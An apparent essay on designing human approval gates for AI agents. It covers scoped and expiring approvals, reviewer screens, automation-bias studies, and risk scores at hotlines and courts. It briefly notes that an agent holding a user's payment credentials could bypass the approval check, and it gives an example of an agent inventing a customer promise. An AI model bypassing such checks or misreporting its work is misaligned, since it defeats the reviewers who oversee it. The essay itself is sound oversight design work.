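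Suppose a clerk approves a $180 refund to the card ending in 4417, and the agent then raises it to $195 to include postage. The hash no longer matches, so the refund needs a new decision. If the clerk cuts the refund to $90, the system records the original, her edit and the result, and only the $90 version can run. If a payment fails for technical reasons, the program can retry it under a key derived from the same approval, so that the retry doesn't issue a second refund. These controls work only if the agent doesn't hold the password for the payment system. Many coding agents can access the user's credentials and could bypass the check.

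Bindschaedler and colleagues have not tried the design in a live system. They reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions, and their checker sorted 999 invented workflows correctly. In the translation data, copying the earlier decision on an identical source sentence would have contradicted the human translator's actual decision in about a third of cases. Last month's approval of a refund is likewise weak grounds for approving a similar one today.

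Approval should also expire. *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, by Tsipursky, describes an imagined employee who approves a purchase of machinery with a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the shipping address. The scan still confirms who she is, but she never agreed to the changed order. Tsipursky suggests limiting each permission to one narrow action and a few minutes. His article is an opinion piece that doesn't test the proposal, but the logic is hard to fault. The time limit should start when the reviewer approves, because a request may already have waited for hours. The program should also read the order again before paying, in case another clerk has refunded it.

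Tsipursky would cancel an approval only after a material change, while the hash check cancels it after any change. The hash check is simpler and safer, but it would send a refund back to the queue even if the agent had only corrected a spelling mistake in the internal note. The store could leave that note out of the hash and include the amount, card, order and account. For a letter to a customer, the hash has to cover the whole text.

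### Clearer displays and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web to answer questions, and its ordinary display listed every step with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, participants found this display wordy and missed small errors with large effects. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong, most often because the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Only half of the participants whose agent guessed the price noticed.

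The second study compared three summary designs for finished work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap is only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes a process look reasonable even when one step contains a guess.

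In the third study, the researchers added the list to the full display. Each requirement had a green tick if met, a yellow question mark if unknown and a red cross if contradicted, and clicking on it led to the relevant screenshot. When people identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. They judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% on the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the ordinary display.

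The ticks may have contributed. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. One participant remarked that the tick seemed "100% confident". In Hossain and colleagues' study, the arranged screen drew its facts from a separate record and gave no verdict, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than it did with the log. The two studies used different tasks and people, so this comparison is only suggestive. It still seems wise to reserve green ticks for what a program has checked against a record, and to mark everything else as unknown.

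### What to show about the score

AWS warns that reviewers will trust high scores too much if nobody explains what the scores mean or where they fail. Four additions would make a score much harder to misread.

The score's direction should appear next to the number, for example "62 of 100, higher means riskier", because products differ on whether a higher score means more or less risk. Colour alone is not enough, since some readers can't distinguish red from green.

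The reasons shown with a trust score should come from the scorer's own calculation and name the signals that moved the score, such as a card added an hour ago. If a language model produced the score, its written explanation may not describe what led to the number, so the screen should label it as the model's comment and link each factual claim to a record.

The reviewer needs to see the error rate among past cases with similar scores, because an uncalibrated score doesn't show how often such cases go wrong. For a store's refunds that scored about 80, the screen should show "40 of 500 were fraudulent" and not just 8%, because 1 of 12 is nearly the same share but much weaker evidence. When harm is rare but expensive, the screen should also show the possible loss, since a 1% risk sounds negligible even with $5,000 at stake.

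A list of what the scorer did not check is the easiest item to forget. A score as low as 12 for a refund means little if the scorer never opened the photographs, but a reviewer who knows this can open them herself. Without the list, she may reasonably assume that the scorer checked everything.

AWS also suggests showing similar past decisions and flagging scores that differ sharply from the average for that type of operation. This helps a reviewer spot a refund five times the usual size. But colleagues may have approved the past cases out of habit, so the record of past decisions should also show how they turned out. AWS sensibly advises against automated quality measures for anything the reviewer could verify in ten seconds. The score should appear below the evidence, because seeing a number first can pull the reviewer's judgement towards it.

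### Won't a fuller screen slow and tire the reviewer?

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took twice as long with the fuller screens and found them more tiring. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, so the study can't show how people would respond to the screens after a hundred. The advice for practitioners is accordingly to limit what reviewers are shown. Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* says the government advises keeping approval requests "contextual and digestible".

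The extra time costs little, however. The volunteers took 17 seconds longer with the arranged screen than with the barest one, which costs 14 cents at $30 an hour. If the store's clerks behaved like the volunteers, the extra wrongful refusals would cost about $1.17 more per harmless request, but the clerks would approve 31 fewer of every 100 harmful requests. With $5,000 at stake, the arranged screen is worth its cost once the chance that a request is harmful exceeds about 0.085%. For a $180 refund, that chance has to exceed about 2.3%. A short screen is therefore enough for small refunds, while account changes should get the arranged one.

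At 33 seconds each, the store's 218 flagged requests would take one person two hours, compared with 29 hours at the eight minutes each assumed earlier. Real cases will take longer, because the volunteers had all the evidence in front of them and a clerk may have to phone a customer. But the comparison suggests that much of the time in a slow review is spent collecting facts, which a program can do before the clerk opens the case.

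Fatigue also depends on how many requests arrive. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they can neither inspect nor control. A company that designs its own approval gate can send people fewer requests and explain each one better.

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted an overview with details one click away. This keeps the screen short, but some participants left screenshots unopened when several supported the same point. Anything that could reverse the decision, such as the quoted restriction or a contradicted claim, should therefore be visible without a click.

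When the reviewer is a second AI model, more detail can cause a different problem, which is that it rejects more correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave AI reviewers increasingly detailed records of how another system had done its work. The reviewers found at least 99% of the planted errors on average at every level of detail, but with the fullest records they rejected about 21 percentage points more of the correct work. The extra detail made no difference to some models, so an organisation that uses an AI reviewer should test its own.

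### Two filled-in screens

The screens below use invented figures for the household goods store. The first shows a message held at the input gate. The scorer gave it a low risk score, but the possible loss is large enough to justify a review.

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | May the agent act on this request to change an account's email address? |
| Message, word for word | "I can't get into my old mailbox. Please switch my account to the new address below." |
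| Sender | Signed in at 14:02 with the correct password, on a device new to this account |
| Store's rule | The account holder must confirm a change of address |
| Earlier events | Two days ago, someone added a delivery address in another city (link to the record) |
| Consequence | The new mailbox would receive password-reset links. Whoever controls it could order on the saved card and ship to the new delivery address. Possible loss: $5,000 |
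| Risk score | 34 of 100, higher means riskier. Of 400 past requests that scored 30–39, 4 were fraudulent |
| Reasons | Raised by the new device. Lowered by the correct password and an account four years old |
| Not checked | Events before today's session; whether the owner of the old mailbox knows of the request |
| Choices | Confirm by phone, admit, refuse, or pass to security |
| If nobody answers | Refuse after 24 hours and tell the customer how to reach a person |
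| Approval covers | This message and this new address, once, within ten minutes |

The score is low partly because the scorer looked only at today's session. The reviewer can see that the new delivery address and the new mailbox together would give a thief everything he needs. She could normally write to the old mailbox, but an honest customer who has lost it could not answer, so she should phone the number that was on file before the recent changes.

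The second screen is for the output gate. A clerk has already approved the refund for the cracked coffee machine, and the agent has written a reply to the customer.

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | May this reply go to the customer? |
| Reply, word for word | "We have refunded $180 to your card. The money will arrive within two days. You may keep the machine." |
| "Refunded $180" | Supported. The payment system shows $180 to the card ending in 4417, sent at 10:42 |
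| "Within two days" | Contradicted. The refund policy allows up to ten days |
| "You may keep the machine" | Unknown. No record of such an offer |
| Grounding score | 0.58 of 1, higher means better supported; the store holds replies below 0.70. Of 200 past replies that scored 0.50–0.65, 46 contained a wrong statement |
| Not checked | Promises that staff made by phone |
| Consequence | The customer may hold the store to both promises. The refund goes ahead whatever the reviewer decides |
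| Choices | Send, edit and send, or return to the agent with a comment |
| If nobody answers | After four hours, send a standard message confirming the refund |
| Approval covers | This exact text, once |

The reviewer can change "two days" to "ten days" in a few seconds, but needs to ask whoever approved the refund about the sentence on the machine. The store would lose the returned machine if the agent invented the offer and the reviewer left it in, and the customer could fairly complain if a colleague made the offer and the reviewer cut it.

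## How strongly does a score sway the person who reads it?

The sample screens put the risk score below the evidence so the reviewer looks at the order and the photographs first. This placement helps only if a score can change her decision. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that it can, sometimes by a lot. The effect is smaller when people know the task well, and some of the published percentages mean less than they seem to.

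### Two ways to go wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert or recommendation despite contradicting evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in airline-type cockpits. They attribute both errors to using the automated cue as a shortcut instead of checking carefully.

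At the store, a reviewer would make a commission error if she refused a refund request because its risk score was 85, even though the order was genuine and the photograph showed the crack. An omission error could occur if the email-address change from the sample screen scored only 12 because the thief had the right password. Seeing no warning, the reviewer might approve the change without opening the account history, which would have made her suspicious. Under the store's assumed costs, the wrong refusal loses $20 and the wrong approval $5,000.

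The two errors can overlap. If the screen adds "recommended: approve" to the score of 12, a reviewer who approves the thief's request both follows wrong advice and misses a problem.

### The flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared the errors people made in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Both that report and *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000), a news account of the 1999 paper, describe 80 students in two groups.

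Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

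Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the people without the aid performed better. In the NASA report, they did so only on the events where the aid failed. Overall, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others, because it helped them on the 88 ordinary events. These figures imply that the aid gained about 0.13 correct responses per ordinary event and lost about 0.52 each time it failed. At those rates, the students would have done better without the aid if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events. This calculation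 counts every mistake equally, which the store can't do when one kind costs 250 times as much as the other.

The students followed the aid even though they knew it could be wrong. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Knowing that it made mistakes evidently didn't get them to check the gauge in each case.

A second person didn't help either. In a later experiment in the same report, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed as many silent events and followed as many wrong instructions as the solo students. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have caught more, but the result supports the earlier doubt about a second reviewer who reads the same score.

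### Saved effort

Agreeing with a score usually takes less work than disagreeing. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that difference on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI" above it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

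Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. The paper's abstract presents this as a harmful shortcut, but the same workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions. They were slightly more accurate than the other workers (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

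The store could still lose money from such a rule. If its form requires a written reason for refusals but not for approvals, clerks will probably approve more requests, both good and bad. Their accuracy might stay the same while losses rise, because a wrong approval costs the store far more than a wrong refusal.

Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this made no consistent difference to the result. The sum may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best.

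### Deference to a better judge

A reviewer may also assume that the system knows more than she does, or that watching for problems is now its job. Skitka asked the students who had the aid what they thought of it. Those who said it made them more accurate, or let them off-load responsibility, made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). But they answered after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had just behaved.

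Beck and colleagues avoided that problem by asking about attitudes to AI a week before the task. Workers who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, even though sceptical workers rejected more correct suggestions. However, fewer than half of the 2,784 workers had taken the survey. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so people who distrust AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

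A log of which records a clerk opened would help to show whether she was saving effort or deferring to the score. A clerk who is saving effort never opens the order history, while one who defers to the score may open it, see the new delivery address and decide that the scorer must have allowed for it.

### The pull of a first number

Anchoring is the tendency for a number that someone has just seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

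weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a clerk reads a refund request and puts the chance of fraud at 20%. She then sees a calibrated score of 60% and settles on 38%. She moved 18 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the score, so the weight is 18 / 40, or 0.45.

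Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found almost the same weight among medical specialists. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate shown. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the specialist's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Participants judged half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

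It is sensible for a specialist to move about halfway towards the estimate of an adviser who is equally good and makes different mistakes. But the specialists also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though by less, which suggests a bias.

The researchers also counted how often the AI changed a verdict. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. Of 560 assessments made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) went from right to wrong, in line with a wrong AI estimate, and 29 went from wrong to right. The specialists' average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because a shift of a few points near 25% can reverse a verdict, while a large improvement far from 25% reduces the average error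 without changing the verdict.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent (19 with the countdown and 19 without), but their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is tentative.

The 7% is also an imprecise measure of the AI's influence. No group of specialists repeated the task without the AI, and anyone's estimates vary a little from one week to the next, so some of the 38 would have crossed the line anyway. But the 560 include every image on which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anybody, so the share of wrong AI estimates that overturned a correct judgement must be higher than 7%.

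Specialists relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This protects them from bad advice, but it can also make them ignore good advice.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer.

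In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, members of the public followed it in about 18% of trials and cadets in about 8%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so some of the public's switching was probably reasonable. The gap in switching remained after adjusting for practice scores, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it. Their design can't confirm this, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the public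 answered in 2022, three years before the cadets.

Participants followed the human analyst about as often as the AI, so much of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. Members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. At the store, a label such as "validated model" would therefore influence the more discerning clerks most, which is a good reason not to use it unless someone has validated the model.

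### Ignoring the system after false alarms

A reviewer can also trust a system too little. After many false alarms, she may stop taking them seriously and miss a real one. This could happen with the store's scorer, since about 200 of the 218 requests it flags each day are harmless. A clerk who approved every flagged request would be right about 92% of the time and might conclude that the flags are worthless.

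That conclusion would be wrong, because with $5,000 at stake the store loses far less by refusing flagged requests than by approving them. But the clerk sees mostly honest customers and seldom hears about the thieves she let through, so she will learn from experience to ignore the flags.

Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. Their own experiment didn't show this effect. Half of the workers began with three wrong suggestions and half with three right ones, and both groups handled the next seven tables similarly. But three errors may be too few to change a habit, and the store's clerks would see far more errors every day.

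Distrust of an automated system can be deadly in a military setting. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

They also report that both of their groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. The 45% is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 524 trials with any AI advice, and they counted 516, so their count seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI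 agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The same problem affects the results for wrong advice. Some participants had already chosen the wrong answer when the AI suggested it, so they could not switch to it. The 18% and 8% figures probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer.

### Studies that found little or no bias

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines why studies of AI recommendations disagree. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The count is slightly unreliable, because the list of nine names one study twice and its subgroups add up to ten, but it is fairly clear that most of the studies found the bias.

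Five of the studies that found the bias used online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with professional training, such as medical students, but gave them work unlike their own. Another three tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks.

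Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no reason to care do the minimum and accept whatever the system offers. This is plausible, though the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no effect. Task difficulty could also explain the pattern, because most studies that found the bias asked for predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present. The dozen studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

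The pathologists' results show that familiarity with the work doesn't completely remove a score's influence. The survey is mildly encouraging about a clerk who has handled returns for years and knows what a cracked tank looks like. It is less informative about her two-hundredth request of the week, because experiments are usually short and approval fatigue takes time to build up.

### When the administrator is not a specialist

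Many organisations will send held requests to an administrator who knows the systems but not the subject. Beck and colleagues' results suggest which mistakes such a person will catch. Their workers noticed 82% of wrong suggestions that contained a spelling error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong year or category. When the figure was in the table but broke one of the task's definitions, they noticed only 31%, fewer than the half they would have caught by guessing yes or no at random, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

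Deference alone doesn't explain this, because workers also rejected good advice. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. The workers couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, so they went by what looked right.

A store administrator could see that a refund exceeds the original payment or that the agent has picked the wrong order. She probably couldn't see that the agent has applied the wrong tax rule to a business customer in another country, so she would have no grounds to question a low risk score in that case.

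Looking things up may not solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people without specialist knowledge to judge long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. After researching online, they became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. People who expect an answer to be right may look for support and stop once they find it.

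Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. People who do this improve the result only on questions they could have answered themselves, and they have fewer chances to do so as models improve.

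An administrator working outside her field can still be sensible to accept the score. If the scorer is right 95% of the time and she would be right 60% of the time, she should follow it. But her approval then adds no safety, and the organisation shouldn't count it as an independent check. She needs an easy way to say "I can't judge this" and pass the request to someone who can. Otherwise, the log will record her approval as a second check even though only the scorer has assessed the request.

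### Why frequent agreement doesn't prove bias

A reviewer who agrees with the score 95% of the time may be following it blindly, or both may be right. Suppose two clerks each decide 100 requests, and the scorer's recommendation is right for 95 of them.

| | Accepts when the recommendation is right (95 cases) | Accepts when it is wrong (5 cases) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
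| Anna | 95 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Ben | 90 | 5 | 95% | 90% |

The two clerks, Anna and Ben, agree with the scorer equally often, so their agreement rates don't show that Anna catches all of its mistakes and Ben catches none. A reviewer who never sees the score will also often agree with it. If she and the scorer are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or about 90%.

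Ben's five wrong acceptances don't prove automation bias either. The requests may have come with forged photographs that would have fooled him without any score. To measure the score's influence, the store would have to compare people who saw it with people who judged the same requests without it:

sway = error rate with a wrong score shown − error rate with no score shown

In the flight simulator, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not signal, and students without it missed 3%, so the sway was about 38 percentage points. The other experiments don't allow a direct calculation of this figure. Beck and colleagues showed everyone a suggestion, Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task unaided, and in Kahn and colleagues' experiment the people who received no advice could not change their answers.

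How often staff override a score does not show, on its own, whether they are checking it. If a public office overrides 3% of its risk scores, the scores may be excellent or the officials may have stopped checking. The office can find out which only by looking at cases where the score was wrong, and it may never identify those cases if it approves whatever scores well.

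## What happened when officials decided from risk scores?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, made it possible to see what officials do when a risk score is wrong. Screeners at the county's child-protection hotline take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score with most reports, and it later discovered that the fault had distorted some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the screeners' decisions with the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen.

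Hotlines, courts and job centres have used risk scores on real cases for years. Software rates each case and an official decides, much as a reviewer does at an approval gate. Their experience is a useful check on the short experiments, although the officials work under different conditions from those at the household goods store.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny's score runs from 1 to 20, with 20 the riskiest. Two statistical models estimate how likely each child is to end up in care outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The screener sees the highest score of any child in the report. If the score for care outside the home is 18 or more, the software labels the report as requiring investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

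The fault made database queries return zeros for some facts, including some about a family's earlier contact with the child-welfare service. Most scores stayed close to their correct value, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports, excluding those the county had to investigate by law regardless of score.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
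| Labelled mandatory because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners closed a third of the reports labelled mandatory, even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval. They also investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest scores. They investigated reports scored 11–15 about twice as often when the score was too low as when it wasn't, so they must have noticed something the score had left out. The investigators' findings support those decisions. Among the families they visited after a score of 11–15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

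The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the highest band, they treated overstated scores much like correct ones, and the families in those reports may have faced investigations they didn't need. Even in the highest band, they investigated 57% of the reports wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with about 45% of all reports. The label may have influenced them, though some of these reports probably should have scored just below the cutoff.

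Before the county introduced the tool, screeners investigated 58% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. With the tool, they investigated these reports about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This makes the rise hard to explain, because if the displayed scores had caused it, reports with badly understated scores shouldn't have shared in it.

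This may be partly because De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores later, from records that staff had since updated. An investigation can change those records, for example by identifying a different adult as the suspect. If such changes tended to raise a family's recalculated score, the screeners would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider these updates less important than the fault itself, and they may be right, but the result is still somewhat uncertain.

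The paper gives two likely reasons for the screeners' success. They could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and nobody knows whether colleagues hired later would do as well.

The screen showed no reasons for a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records. The reasons on the store's approval screen might also have either effect. If "no earlier claims" appears there because a query failed, a clerk can find the mistake only by opening the account history.

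### A randomised trial with child-protection teams

The Allegheny data can't show whether the score protected children, because the county gave it to all its screeners at once. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; revised February 2026) reports a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children, and whether officials could see the score was randomised by household.

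In this county, teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to go through new reports. Someone read the report aloud, colleagues looked up the family's history, and a team member then read out the score if it was available. The team had to reach a unanimous decision, and it investigated about 30% of reports. The score estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years, which was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the service and ignored the new report.

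Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, which the child-protection service doesn't control. When teams could see the score, injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations, which chance would produce about 5 times in 100. The most striking result was a fall in the share of children with the most extreme harm, from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance.

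The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring families more often than before. They chose different families at every level of the score, and investigators found an injured child in about 11% of cases instead of 6%. The children whose reports they closed went on to suffer less harm than those in the comparison group.

According to the meeting notes, teams with the score more often mentioned custody, siblings, and whether the reported problem was new, which may explain the gains. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the current report. The gains came almost entirely from hard cases, such as those in which the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have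 helped by reminding the team to consider the family's past.

They also estimated the results of automatically investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the software, teams that saw the score did at least as well as this automatic rule, though the difference could have been due to chance. The rule would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. Measuring only how often staff followed the Colorado tool would have suggested that it had no effect.

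The 2026 version corrects two errors in earlier drafts. A fault in the statistical software had made the score's effect on gaps between social groups look highly significant, but the corrected estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts had also included 544 children whose teams had not used the tool, which made it falsely appear that teams with the score investigated high-scoring families less often.

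The main findings hold up, but they come from one county, and the study belongs to a research programme led partly by the tool's designer, Rhema Vaithianathan. Grimon and Mills cite a similar evaluation elsewhere that found slightly shorter discussions but was too small to detect effects on children.

### Judges and release before trial

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person may go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The judge may accept a signed promise to return to court or demand a cash deposit. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

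Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. The additional releases came with somewhat more missed court dates and crime before trial.

Judges don't necessarily make better decisions when they depart from a recommendation. Albright (2023) found that bail officials differed in how closely they followed the software's recommendations, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier version of Albright's paper identified two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores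 more often for Black defendants.

Judges also have their own reasons to depart from a score. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) summarises a report by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on Kentucky and Virginia, where the system for selecting and retaining judges rewards those who appear tough on crime. According to the report, risk assessments did not meaningfully reduce imprisonment in either state.

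*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts. The judges cited risk scores selectively, to justify harsh decisions that eased pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A clerk at the store could do the same, citing a score of 85 to refuse a rude customer and ignoring the same score for a regular.

The best test of how a score affects a judge comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied the Public Safety Assessment, which rates defendants using their age and criminal history. Court staff calculated it for every case, but the judge received the printout, with a recommendation, only if the case number was even. Percentages calculated from their counts for the first 1,891 cases show that the printout made little difference.

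| | Without the assessment (943 cases) | With the assessment (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail below $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The trial was small enough that it could have missed a shift of up to about four percentage points in the share released on a promise. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the assessment made decisions milder for women and stricter for high-risk men. The figures are preliminary, and according to Grimon and Mills the trial involved only one judge. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and often heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and earlier offences.

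Judges who had the recommendation followed it in about 70% of cases, according to later work on the same trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite in their review of AI in the courts (*Man and Machine*, 2026). But much of that agreement would have occurred anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which reanalyses the trial, reports that the judge and a recommendation the judge did not see both favoured release on a promise in 54.1% of the cases decided without the printout. Following the recommendation more closely might not have helped either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it called for cash bail unnecessarily often and led to more errors than the judge made alone.

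Members of the public responded more to a score than the Dane County judge did. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict from short profiles whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the software alone. The score reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its influence on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. The participants heard no lawyers and faced no voters, so the study shows how a score affects predictions, which are only part of a judge's decision.

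In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. They cite frequent overrides, the Dane County result, and Virginia, where the influence of the scores declined over time. An earlier analysis of 22 studies found a larger effect. The odds of imprisonment with a risk tool were 0.63 times the odds without one, which would cut a 50% imprisonment rate to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

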